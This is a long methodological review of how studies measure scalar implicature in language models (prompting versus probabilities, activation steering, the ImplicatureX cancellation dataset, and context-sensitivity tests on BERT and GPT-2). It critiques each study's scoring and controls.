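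Cho's results reversed Hu and Levy's ranking. Prompts produced the enriched reading more often than direct probabilities in every condition except some single judgements by the smaller Flan-T5 models, where all scores were low. The gap was widest in Qwen2, whose direct scores were very low and whose paired choices were almost perfect in several cases. Larger Flan-T5 models generally did better with prompts than smaller ones, but size made no consistent difference in Qwen2. None of the three wordings was reliably best. Cho concludes that neither method is better overall. This is fair, because a higher rate of enriched readings is not necessarily a better result.

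The two methods also gave different results for individual items. Cho reports 36 correlations between the direct measure and a prompted one, across six models, three wordings and two settings. Twenty of them lie between 0.10 and 0.25, and nine are negative. The highest is 0.27, which means one measure accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other.

Another weakness of the paired choice is that Cho treats "The movie is excellent" as the literal reading of "The movie is good", when the literal reading is "good and possibly excellent". A strictly literal reader can conclude neither option but would still have to choose one. The paired choice cannot distinguish this reader from one who draws the implicature, which may partly explain why scores were higher there than in single judgements.

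### Accuracy without scalar diversity

Cho's accuracy score counts the enriched reading as correct for every pair. The people in Ronai and Xiang's experiment chose that reading 38.7% of the time, so a model that matched them exactly would have an accuracy of about 39%. A model with 100% accuracy would infer "not exhausted" from "tired" as readily as "not completely" from "partially", which people don't do.

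To detect this, Cho ranked the 60 pairs by how strongly they trigger the implicature and measured how steeply accuracy fell along the ranking. Cho does not state a unit for the slopes, but the values fit percentage points per place in the ranking. If human rates fell evenly from 95% to 2.5% across the 60 pairs, the slope would be about −1.6.

| Model | Direct | Single judgement, three prompts | Paired choice, three prompts |
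|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | −1.52 | −0.25 to −0.39 | −1.15 to −2.05 |
| Flan-T5 Base | −1.90 | −1.40 to −2.21 | −1.49 to −2.01 |
| Flan-T5 Large | −1.17 | −1.40 to −2.37 | −2.16 to −2.28 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.28 | −0.54 to −2.06 | 0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.31 | −1.46 to −1.58 | 0 |
| Qwen2 7B | −0.29 | −1.21 to −2.25 | 0 for two prompts, −1.91 for the other |

In paired choice, Qwen2 gave the enriched reading for nearly every pair, with a slope of zero in eight of nine conditions. It may be overgeneralising the implicature, or it may be biased towards answering "1". Hu and Levy, and Song and colleagues, ran their paired prompts in both orders to rule out such a bias. In the ninth condition, which used the instruction prompt, Qwen2 7B's answers again varied between pairs. This suggests that the zero slopes come from the task and not from a fixed interpretation of the words.

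The steep slopes are harder to interpret than the zeros. If accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 0% over 60 pairs, the slope would be about −1.7. The steepest possible slope is −2.5, which requires 100% on the top 30 pairs and 0% on the rest. Flan-T5 Large came close to this limit, with −2.37 for two prompts, so its accuracy must have fallen almost all at once. Cho, however, describes slopes in this region as smooth declines.

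Cho also does not specify whether the ranking comes from human rates or from the model's own answers. A model with fewer than a billion parameters would be unlikely to reproduce the human order almost exactly, so I would guess Cho ranked the pairs separately for each condition.

 

If so, a steep slope means that the model distinguishes between word pairs, but not that it draws the same distinctions as people. A slope of zero with near-perfect accuracy has the same interpretation under either ranking.

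Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) had earlier found the opposite error in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*. They first tested whether models could identify the stronger of two adjectives, and GPT-4 ordered 67% to 85% of pairs correctly, depending on the dataset. They then used 152 items, each with answers from about 40 people to a question like Ronai and Xiang's. They set the correct answer to "yes" if at least half of the people had drawn the inference, which made 37 items "yes" and 115 "no".

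GPT-4 answered "no" to at least 90% of the items. When Lin and colleagues let it answer freely, it explained that "likely" does not explicitly rule out "certain". This is true of the literal meaning, but people confidently infer "not certain" from "likely". GPT-4's macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies the "yes" items and the "no" items, was 0.70. Answering "no" every time would have scored about 0.43, and the much smaller Flan-T5-XXL scored 0.82.

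GPT-4 almost always kept to the literal meaning, while Qwen2 almost never did in paired choice. Neither study tested a current frontier model, so newer models may not make these errors. But in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model still gave every sentence with "only" the maximum rating of 5, while people averaged 4.31. High accuracy on "some" and "all" is also weak evidence that models draw the inference, because Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that models can get those items right without seeing the speaker's words.

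### How the scoring method changes the verdict

Prompted answers and direct probabilities each come in several versions, and the choice between them can matter as much as the choice of model. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, scored the same items in five ways:

- **Free generation:** the model writes an answer, and a person decides whether it is correct.
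- **String scoring:** the researcher compares the probabilities of the full answer options.
- **Label scoring:** the prompt lists the options with labels such as A and B, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the labels.
- **Rating:** the model rates each option on a five-point scale.
- **Embedding similarity:** the researcher compares the numerical representations of the question and each option.

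The items covered irony, metaphor, indirect speech and four other phenomena, but not scalar implicatures. The four models were LLaMA-2 7B, Flan-T5-XL and two OpenAI models that the company has since withdrawn. For one of the OpenAI models, free generation, string scoring and label scoring each performed best on some phenomena. Label scoring was the most stable method overall and gave the best results for three of the four models. Ratings took more computation and brought no clear benefit.

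Cho's paired choice, a form of label scoring, produced Qwen2's flat results. A method can therefore be stable and score well while failing to detect the variation that a scalar test is meant to measure. Tsvilodub and colleagues also warn that having so many reasonable methods makes it easy to report one that gives flattering results. Lin and colleagues, for instance, reported the best of three scoring strategies for each model whose probabilities they could read.

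Human scalar implicature rates also depend on the method. Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019) showed 200 people cards with one or two animals and asked them to judge a blindfolded character's guesses, in *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*. On the critical trials, the card had a cat and a dog, and the guess was "There is a cat on the card" or "There is a cat or a dog on the card". Some participants could answer only "right" or "wrong", while others had up to five options.

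| Guess | Two options: "wrong" | Five options: "wrong" | Five options: anything except "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a cat" | 14% | 2% | 76% |
| "There is a cat or a dog" | 38% | 6% | 63% |

With five options, most people called both guesses "kinda right", so the rate of exhaustivity inferences for "There is a cat" is 2% or 76%, depending on how the researcher classifies that answer. Jasbi and colleagues doubt that listeners either draw an implicature or don't. They suggest that people judge how likely a cooperative speaker would be to say the sentence, then choose "right" or "kinda right" based on that probability. Comparing people with a model is meaningful only if both get the same question and options. The model's probabilities may suit such graded judgements better than its single most likely answer.

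### Steering the model's internal activations

A prompt can change how a model interprets a task, so Cho also tried to avoid prompts altogether. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, worked with activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The method takes the activations for three sentences, such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and the same sentence with "all" and with "not all". Subtracting the "all" activations from the "not all" activations gives a direction v, which Cho estimated from three examples per word pair and then used for every item. Cho then shifted the activations h of the sentence with the weaker word along this direction:

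h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the shift. Cho counted a reading as enriched if h′ was closer to the "not all" sentence than to the "all" sentence.

The dataset combined 121 word pairs from four studies of scalar diversity, with 100 examples of each pair. Cho sorted the pairs into five grades, from A, which includes "some" and "all", to E, which includes "ugly" and "hideous". Uniform steering used the same α for every pair, while graded steering used the largest α for grade A and the smallest for grade E. Cho tested versions of Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. Without steering, enriched readings were rare in all four. The table gives the average increase in the share of enriched readings for two of them.

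| Grade | Llama 3, uniform | Llama 3, graded | OLMo, uniform | OLMo, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

Cho concludes that the models' internal representations encode graded sensitivity to word pairs, and that graded steering recovers it. But the grades determined how strongly Cho steered each pair, so a larger effect in grade A than in grade E is mostly built into the design. Uniform steering is the fairer test, and it shifted grade E more than grade A in all four models, the opposite of the human pattern.

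Cho's other evidence is a rank correlation between each pair's reading before and after steering. It was between −0.02 and 0.05 for uniform steering and between 0.27 and 0.39 for graded steering. This could mean that the models already leaned slightly towards the human order. It could also be that pairs that start closer to the enriched reading need a smaller push to reach it. A strong uniform push would hide this effect by moving nearly every pair.

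The direction v is also a doubtful measure of implicature. Only the enriched sentences contain a negation, so v may largely represent the difference between negative and positive sentences. Cho changed the activations only after extracting them, so the models never produced any text from the shifted state. A more informative experiment would apply the shift while the model is running, raise α in the same small steps for every pair, and record the value at which the model's answer changes. If the answer changed for "some" before "ugly", and the order matched human rates, the gradation would have to come from the model.

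### Which readout suits which question

| What the researcher wants to know | Readout | What she has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model expect a speaker to withdraw an inference or keep it? | Direct probabilities of the continuations | The same continuations after an answer with "only" and after a plain answer |
| Does the model conclude what a listener would conclude? | Prompted judgements, with the question that people answered | Order of the options, answers without the speaker's sentence, and human rates for each word pair |
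| What will a user of the model see? | Free generation | A person's reading of the answers, over several samples |
| Do the model's internal states distinguish strong from weak implicatures? | Steering while the model runs | The same strength for every word pair |

Cancellation mainly concerns what a speaker can say next, so direct probabilities suit it better than they suit Cho's question about what follows from "The movie is good". They are also the natural choice for base models, which are not trained to answer questions. For scalar diversity, a prompted single judgement is closer to what participants did in the human experiments. Researchers should report the rate for each pair alongside the human rate instead of a single accuracy.

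A well-controlled success on one method still counts when the model fails on the other. If "only" affects a model's continuations but not its answers to questions, the model has learned something about how speakers use the word that it cannot apply when asked. A success without controls, such as Qwen2's near-perfect paired choices, is much weaker evidence than either result.

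## Withdrawing an implicature in English dialogue

Shin and Trott measured whether a model expects a speaker to withdraw an inference. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues built ImplicatureX, a dataset of 271 short English texts and conversations, to test whether models, as listeners, are as good as people at giving up a conclusion they have just drawn when a speaker withdraws it.

In the paper's opening example, Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with, and Aya answers, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Bo will conclude that Cai needs help with the drinks. If Aya adds, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now," Bo should drop that conclusion, or at least hold it less firmly.

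### The items

| Type | Items | Source | Inference | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 46 | Telephone conversations | "Some places nail them for tax", so not all places do | "I think they all do that now." |
| Discourse | 31 | *Wall Street Journal* articles | Growers have bred Fuji apples to age as well as Granny apples, so Fujis last as long | Flaws in the experiments cast doubt on this |
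| Synthetic conversation | 144 | Earlier test sets | C was looking for someone to do a job, so you can help by doing it | "Though they must be done by now." |
| Natural conversation | 50 | Telephone conversations | "We're close to the golf course", so they play golf near home | "Unfortunately the house is taking up time." |

The scalar items come from the recordings that Degen used. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues wrote the withdrawals for these items and for the synthetic conversations. In the natural conversations, the withdrawals are the actual words of one of the people on the phone.

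"I think they all do that now" directly contradicts "not all", although "now" could mean that the speaker is describing a change, not taking anything back. The remark about the house only gives a reason to doubt that the speakers play much golf.

Two linguists judged whether each inference was plausible and whether the withdrawal worked. Both checked the first of six batches, and one of them checked the other five alone. On the shared batch they agreed about plausibility in 85% of cases and about the withdrawal in 86%, mostly on items they both accepted. Each linguist rejected seven inferences as implausible, but only three were the same. The checks led to 18 new inferences, 27 new withdrawals and the removal of seven items.

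Ninety people recruited online then rated how likely each inference was, on a scale from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 7 ("absolutely certain"). Five people rated each item with the withdrawal, and five others rated it without.

### Three scores

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues define their scores using the common ground, the set of beliefs that people in a conversation assume they share. G(b | c, u) is the probability of belief b in the common ground, given the context c and the utterance u. The symbol ¬b means that b is false, and u× is the remark that withdraws the inference.

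- **Implicature recognition:** the belief is more probable than its negation after the utterance, G(b | c, u) > G(¬b | c, u).
- **Cancellation recognition:** the belief is less probable after the withdrawal than before it, G(b | c, u, u×) < G(b | c, u).
- **Belief update:** both of these hold for the same item.

To estimate G for a model, they asked it whether b was true or false and compared the probabilities of the two options. For the first scalar item in the table above, b is "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax." Here are invented probabilities of "True" for three models.

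| Model | After "Some places nail them for tax" | After "I think they all do that now" | Implicature | Cancellation | Belief update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.95 | 0.94 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | No | Yes | No |

Any fall in probability, however small, counts as a cancellation. Model B therefore gets the same score as model A, although it still assigns a probability close to 1 to the inference that some places don't do it.

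The first score, recognition, has a different weakness, which is that it depends only on the level of belief after the utterance, while cancellation is a change in belief. A model that already believed b before anyone spoke therefore passes.

### People and models

The table gives belief-update scores for people and three of the models.

| Type | People | Qwen 3 32B with thinking | GPT-5.4 with thinking | Llama 3.3 70B |
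|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Discourse | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Synthetic conversation | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Natural conversation | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Natural conversation is the hardest type for both people and models, and the gap between them is widest there. The best score among the large, recent models that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compare in their main text is 0.40. Four other open models in the appendix scored between 0.44 and 0.54.

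A low belief-update score can mean that a model didn't draw the inference, or that it drew the inference but didn't give it up. Multiplying the shares by 50 distinguishes these cases.

| | Natural conversations in which it drew the inference | Of those, conversations in which it then lowered its belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 36 |
| Qwen 3 32B with thinking | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 23 |
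| GPT-5.4 with thinking | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | 12 |

Qwen 3 lowered its belief in 20 of the 21 conversations where it had drawn the inference, a slightly higher rate than people's. Nearly all of its shortfall relative to people comes from the 29 conversations where it never drew the inference. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 3 27B have trouble both drawing the inference and withdrawing it.

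This depends heavily on the recognition score, which is defined differently for people and models. A model counts as recognising an implicature if it assigns a higher probability to "True" than to "False". For people, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues converted each rater's answers to z-scores and counted an implicature as recognised if the item's average was above zero. An average above zero only means that the raters found the implicature more likely than they found the average item. Half of the test items each rater saw included a withdrawal, which pulled the average down. A rater who gave a middling 4 to every item without a withdrawal and a 2 to every item with one would count as recognising every implicature without finding any of them likely.

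The raters also practised on six examples first, and had to try again if they rated an intact inference as unlikely or a withdrawn one as likely. The prompt for the models contained no examples. People recognised all 46 scalar implicatures, whereas in Degen's study fewer than half of the ratings for sentences from the same recordings were above the midpoint. The practice and the lenient threshold may explain this difference, although the sampling and the linguists' checks could also have favoured clear cases.

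So people's score of 0.72 is probably too high to serve as a target for the models. Counting raw ratings above the midpoint would give a fairer target. The models would probably still do worse than people on natural conversations, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

### Model size

The appendix includes smaller versions of the open models. These are their belief-update scores, in order of size.

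| Family | Parameters (billions) | Scalar | Natural conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 0.57, 0.33, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.28, 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | 3, 8, 70 | 0.46, 0.80, 0.89 | 0.10, 0.16, 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 0.37, 0.67, 0.72, 0.80, 0.76 | 0.04, 0.14, 0.20, 0.28, 0.24 |
| Qwen 3, thinking off | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 0, 0.57, 0.30, 0.83, 0.61, 0.93 | 0, 0.44, 0.48, 0.24, 0.34, 0.40 |

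Llama and Qwen 2.5 mostly improve with size, but Gemma 3 gets worse on natural conversations, and its smallest version has the highest score of any model, 0.54. This is probably because the smallest Gemma tends to answer "True". When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the conversations and asked about the beliefs alone, it accepted 92% of those from the natural items, while the largest Gemma accepted 56%. Every belief in ImplicatureX is a plausible implicature, so "True" is always the right answer on the recognition score, which gives an advantage to models that tend to give that answer.

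The smallest Qwen 3 has the opposite bias. It rejected every belief in the dataset, with and without the conversation, so it scored zero. Its cancellation scores were still between 0.46 and 0.74, because its probability of "True" went down after the withdrawal about as often as it went up. A cancellation score of 0.6 from an open model is therefore weak evidence that the model recognized the withdrawal.

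Each natural conversation is worth 0.02, and a score near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.14 from chance alone, so the ups and downs in the Qwen 3 scores may be partly noise. Llama 3.3 70B recognised more discourse implicatures than people did, 0.94 against 0.90, but the difference is a single item. Text length explains little. For Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest rank correlation between length and the probability of the belief was 0.28, and most were close to zero. Kou and colleagues point out that thinking made Qwen 3 recognise fewer scalar implicatures and more cancellations.

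### Beliefs the models already had

The same control, which asks about the belief without the conversation, is most problematic for the scalar items. Nine of the 28 model versions still answered "some, but not all" for all 46 of them, and 25 did so for at least 89%. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the "not all" reading of "some". A simpler explanation is that "some, but not all" is a safe guess about nearly any practice, and a person who had heard nothing would probably agree with it too.

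The table gives the share of beliefs that two models accepted without and with the conversation.

| Type | GPT-5.4 without | GPT-5.4 with | Llama 3.3 70B without | Llama 3.3 70B with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Discourse | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic conversation | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Natural conversation | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.4 accepted many more of the discourse and conversational beliefs when it was given the text, which is good evidence that it drew inferences from what people had said. Llama 3.3 70B accepted many more only for the newspaper items, so its results on both kinds of conversation are hard to attribute to what was said in them.

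The utterance didn't help either model on the scalar items. Across the 28 versions, the share rose in six, stayed the same in seven and fell in 15. For Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 1.00 to 0.48. The models may have switched from judging whether "some, but not all" was plausible to judging whether the speaker had literally said so. The control also used a differently worded question, which could account for some of the change.

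This control was not run on people. The human scores listed beside the models' come from the ordinary condition, so it is unknown how likely people would find these beliefs without the utterance. An experimenter could require the utterance to make the belief more likely, G(b | c, u) > G(b | c), and write items whose beliefs score near 0.5 without the utterance, which leaves room for an increase.

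### Explicit denials, support and irrelevant remarks

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also replaced the withdrawals with explicit denials. For scalar items they used phrases such as "in fact" followed by the "all" sentence. For conversations they used "Though, I don't mean to imply that…", because a flat denial sounded incoherent. Most models did better with the explicit denials. On natural conversations, the cancellation score rose from 0.82 to 0.94 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.64 to 0.90 for Gemma 3 27B.

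They expected a perfect score here, and suggest that models may have difficulty with negation. But the two kinds of denial call for different responses. Someone who hears "in fact, all did" should believe that "not all" is false, whereas someone who hears "I don't mean to imply that" should return to what she believed before the conversation. If she already thought "not all" was probable, she has little reason to think it less probable now, and a model that doesn't change its belief may be right.

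All four versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.48 and 0.50 on the natural conversations with explicit denials, probably because of the scoring method. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated these models' probabilities from ten sampled answers, so if a model answers "False" all ten times before the denial, its estimated probability of "True" is already zero and cannot fall. The GPT models rejected about half or more of these beliefs before the denial. An open model's probability can always fall by a tiny fraction, which counts as a success, so the cancellation scores of the GPT models and the open models can't be compared.

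There were two further controls. In one, the speaker went on to support the inference, for instance by asking the listener to go over and talk to the person who needed help. In the other, the speaker made an irrelevant remark taken at random from another item. The results are for natural conversations.

| Model | Withdrawal: drew the inference, then lowered it | Support: raised its belief | Irrelevant remark: kept its verdict |
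|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 with thinking | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 32B with thinking | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them. They cite GPT-5.4, which scores 0.96 for keeping a belief and 0.32 for changing one in either direction. Those figures match the results for the version with thinking, except that its full result for withdrawals is 0.34.

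The three columns use different standards, and the last column's is the easiest to meet. After an irrelevant remark, a model's probability only has to stay on the same side of 0.5, so a drop from 0.99 to 0.55 would pass. After a supporting remark, the probability has to rise, which is impossible if it was already 1. The tiny Qwen 3 never changed its answer because it always answered "False". A better comparison would use one measure throughout, such as the average change in probability after each kind of remark.

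Work on other kinds of belief also casts doubt on the conclusion. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), models answered a question, learned that some supporting evidence no longer held, and answered again. In one example, candidate B wins because of a priority rule that the researchers then withdraw, but B should still win if B also has the highest score. The models had only a limited ability to keep a conclusion that the remaining evidence supported. Random remarks from other conversations give a model no reason to reconsider, so they are a weak test of whether it keeps a belief for good reasons.

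### Inferences that a speaker can't withdraw

In every ImplicatureX item, the correct response to the withdrawal is to lower the belief, and none of the beliefs are entailments. A model that always believes the latest sentence would therefore do very well, even if it didn't know the difference between "some" and "only some". ImplicatureX tests whether models update their beliefs, but it can't show whether they distinguish cancelable from non-cancelable inferences.

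Another 2026 dataset of implicatures does not fill this gap. Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, compare people and models on eight types. *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models. Pragmatics or Theory of Mind?* (2026), a conference abstract by the same two researchers, lists the types and gives a total of 708 handwritten items. These include "John and Jerry bought a piano", which suggests that they bought it together, and "The water is warm". An earlier talk, *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models* (2025), describes scoring by multiple choice, by probabilities and by open-ended answers. None of these descriptions mentions a condition in which the speaker takes the inference back. One would be easy to add, for example by having the speaker go on to say that John and Jerry bought a piano each.

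Lombardi and Lenci's main complaint is that many studies assume a single correct interpretation when people's interpretations vary. This also applies to ImplicatureX, which reduces five people's ratings of each item to one yes or no.

Halat and Atlamaz (2024), in *ImplicaTR*, came closer to the missing contrast between cancelable and non-cancelable inferences. They name cancellation as one way to tell implicatures from entailments. Their dataset has 19,350 pairs of Turkish sentences, labelled as entailment, implicature, contradiction or neutral. The conclusion that the speaker did not read all of the books is cancelable when drawn from "I read some of the books", which implicates it, but not when drawn from "I read none of the books", which entails it.

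A base version of the dataset contains cancellations, according to its documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *implicatr* page reproduces. In one, the speaker says they will probably listen to a song, then says it is certain. So Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues were not quite the first to collect cancellations, although they claim to be. But Halat and Atlamaz tested models only on the four labels. After training on 12,309 pairs, versions of Gemma and Mistral labelled 98% of new pairs correctly. A model could do this by learning which words go with which label, and the models generalised poorly to kinds of expression that were missing from their training.

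The simplest addition to ImplicatureX would be a second version of each scalar item with "only". The follow-up also needs to be firmer than "I think they all do that now", which could be read as just reporting a change.

| | "Some places nail them for tax. In fact, they all do." | "Only some places nail them for tax. In fact, they all do." |
|---|---|---|
| Do some places not do it? | No | Unclear: the listener may trust either sentence |
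| Did the speaker contradict herself? | No | Yes |

The test should ask whether the speaker has contradicted herself, as well as whether the listener still believes "not all". People often correct themselves, so a sensible listener might take a second sentence saying "all" as a correction, even after "only some". The listener's belief in "not all" would then fall as far as it does after plain "some". But only the speaker who said "only some" has contradicted herself. A model that recognized this, and found no contradiction after plain "some", would know which inference the speaker was free to withdraw. If it gave the same answer about contradiction in both cases, a high belief-update score would show only that it believes whatever it heard last.

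The version with "only" would also help control for prior belief. The researcher could compare the probability of "not all" after "only some", after "some" and with no utterance. People should be nearly certain after "only some" and less certain after "some". If a model's probability is about the same in all three cases, the word "some" has had no effect on its answer.

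## Whether context removes the inference

In the dataset that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues built, the speaker always takes something back, so a model can do well by favoring the most recent statement. Testing what Grice called contextual cancellation prevents this, because the speaker's words stay the same and only the surrounding conversation changes.

| Question | Answer | "Not all of them passed" | "At least one of them passed" |
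|---|---|---|---|
| "Did all the students pass?" | "Some did." | Strong inference | Certain |
| "Did any students pass?" | "Some did." | Weak inference | Certain |

A speaker who knew that everyone had passed would have answered yes to the first question, but "Some did" fully answers the second. "Some did" entails that at least one student passed after either question. If the answer were "Only some did," "not all" would also follow in both cases.

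The question about "any" removes the inference by making "all" irrelevant. Context can also block other steps in Grice's reasoning. The speaker may not know how everyone did, or she may know that everyone failed and avoid saying so out of kindness. A model that infers "not all" by reasoning about the speaker should respond to all of these changes, while one that has only learned to associate "some" with "not all" should respond to none of them.

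### How much "some" varies in real conversation

Linguists long assumed that people's interpretations of "some" vary little with context. In an example from Degen, Dan says "Some of the students failed." If Masha has asked whether the exam was hard, he implies that it was, and if she has asked whether the teacher did a good job, he implies that the teacher did not. In both cases, he also implies that not all of the students failed. Grice called such inferences generalized, meaning that a form of words normally carries them unless special circumstances prevent it. But "all" is relevant to both of Masha's questions, since "All of them failed" would be a stronger answer to either.

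The wide variation in Degen's ratings of "some" was partly predictable from whether the sentence contained "some of". The 243 participants saw each sentence with up to ten preceding utterances. On the seven-point scale, where a high rating means a strong "not all" inference, sentences with "some of" averaged 5 and the others 3.5. Degen explains that "some of the cashews" requires a particular set of cashews that the speaker and listener both have in mind, and a listener can conclude "not all" only about a set she can identify. Even so, 23% of the ratings for "some of" fell below the midpoint. For example, "I wish my mother had had some of those opportunities" averaged 2.4.

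In a separate task, participants compared each sentence with a copy that lacked "some" or "some of". The deletion barely changes the meaning of "My son needed some money", but it changes "Some of the people in our church use birth control" a lot. The "not all" inference tended to be stronger when the deletion changed the meaning more, with a correlation of about 0.5. World knowledge also mattered. A remark about having seen some people go into a nursing home and be happy there averaged 5.7, probably because nobody expects everyone to be happy there.

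Some low ratings may reflect an odd paraphrase rather than a weak inference. "That would take some, but not all, planning" is very awkward English, as Degen acknowledges. Such awkward wording is a reason to distrust the lowest scores, but it doesn't explain the difference in ratings between "some of" and plain "some".

Much of this variation is visible in the sentence itself, so a model could predict a good part of it from the word "of" without using the conversation. In 2020, Sebastian Schuster, Yuxing Chen and Judith Degen trained models to predict how strongly people draw the inference. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* reports that the models' predictions were accurate without the preceding conversation, and that adding it reduced their accuracy. Agreement with human ratings therefore doesn't show that a model uses context.

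### The question test on BERT and GPT-2

In an early test in 2024, Ye-eun Cho, who later tested the 60 word pairs, and Seong mook Kim changed the question and kept the sentence with "some" fixed. They used BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), which each have a little over 100 million parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Unlike GPT-2, BERT reads a whole passage at once, and its developers also trained it to judge whether one sentence follows another.

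Cho and Kim took 198 sentences from the British National Corpus, such as "Some information should be secret." In their first experiment, which had no context, they compared the model's last-layer vector for each sentence with its vectors for a "not all" version ("Not all information should be secret") and a "possibly all" version ("Possibly all information should be secret"). The original sentence was closer to the "not all" version for 170 of the 198 items in BERT and 145 in GPT-2.

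The differences behind these counts were very small. Cho and Kim rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and then applied a logistic function. They took scores above 0.5 as a sign of high similarity, but this formula can only return values between 0.5 and 0.731. GPT-2's average was 0.7309, almost exactly the maximum, and its regression coefficient for the difference between the two readings was 0.00004. BERT's coefficient was 0.004. Differences this small could easily arise because "Possibly all information" is an unusual way to begin a sentence.

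In the second experiment, each sentence answered either "Should all information be secret?" or "Should any information be secret?" Earlier work had found that after a question with "all", people rate an answer with "some" lower and need more effort to process it. Cho and Kim therefore expected a model that draws the inference from context to show higher surprisal after the "all" question. For BERT, they used the probability that the answer follows the question.

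| Model | Median surprisal after "all" | Median surprisal after "any" | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.00045 | 0.00041 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | 6.33 | 6.09 | <0.01 |

Cho and Kim concluded that BERT has "not all" built into its representation of "some", while GPT-2 infers it from the context. BERT treated "some" the same way whether or not the question made "all" relevant. This counts against contextual inference, which has to change with the relevance of "all". But it doesn't show that "not all" is built in, because a model that read "some" as "some and possibly all" after both questions would be just as constant.

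The lack of change in BERT's score is also weak evidence, because the score was already near its limit. Surprisals of 0.00045 and 0.00041 bits both correspond to a probability of about 99.97%, so BERT was almost certain in both conditions that the answer followed the question, perhaps because both sentences were about secret information.

The GPT-2 result has a different problem. Cho and Kim gave the model the question and the whole answer, then measured the probability of the next token, which does not measure how expected the answer was. That probability was about 1.2% after the question with "all" and 1.5% after the question with "any". The difference was consistent across items, so the question did affect GPT-2's predictions, but changing a word earlier in a text nearly always does. To link the effect to the implicature, Cho and Kim would have needed to measure the probability of the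 answer itself and compare it with that of an answer containing "only some".

### Questions that make an alternative expected

In *Expectations in implicatures*, a 2026 conference abstract, Ginige Batlle and Rohde used the same idea with people and a much newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. They compared scalar implicatures with manner implicatures, which arise when a speaker says something in an oddly roundabout way.

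| | Scalar | Manner |
|---|---|---|
| Question that raises the alternative | "Toby's house is tiny, right?" | "Is John's haircut any good?" |
| Question that does not | "Have you been to Toby's house?" | "Anything new with John?" |
| Answer | "It's small." | "It looks like someone went to his head with electric-powered cutting implements." |
| Enriched reading | The house is not tiny | The haircut looks bad |

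The 35 participants and 59 separate runs of ChatGPT each gave 24 responses, for totals of 840 and 1,416. Each item ended with a question such as "Could Manu be conveying that Toby's house is tiny?"

Both people and ChatGPT drew the inferences more often when the question raised the alternative. People's answers shifted by similar amounts for scalar and manner implicatures, while ChatGPT's shifted more sharply for manner implicatures and stayed comparatively stable for scalar ones. Ginige Batlle and Rohde conclude that the model relies on surface cues. A word like "small" is enough to settle its reading of a scalar item, but a manner implicature has no such word, so the model relies on the conversation to interpret it.

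The wording of the items allows another explanation. The enriched answer was always "no" for scalar items and "yes" for manner items. Ginige Batlle and Rohde chose these answers so that participants would not associate the inference with one response, but as a result the type of implicature and the direction of the answer always changed together. Almost anything *could* be what a speaker is conveying, so a model that took "could" at face value would tend to say yes whatever the question. Its answers would count as drawing the manner implicatures and missing the scalar ones. Ginige Batlle and Rohde say it is unclear whether the overall difference between the two types is meaningful or a by-product of the method. Including items with both answer directions for each type would settle this.

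In the scalar example, "Toby's house is tiny, right?" raises the alternative, but it also reveals that Jeanne already thinks the house is tiny, so "It's small" could be a mild way of agreeing with her. "Is Toby's house tiny?" would avoid this. The 59 runs all used one model, so they are not comparable to 59 people. More runs give a more precise estimate of how this model treats these items, but no information about how other models would.

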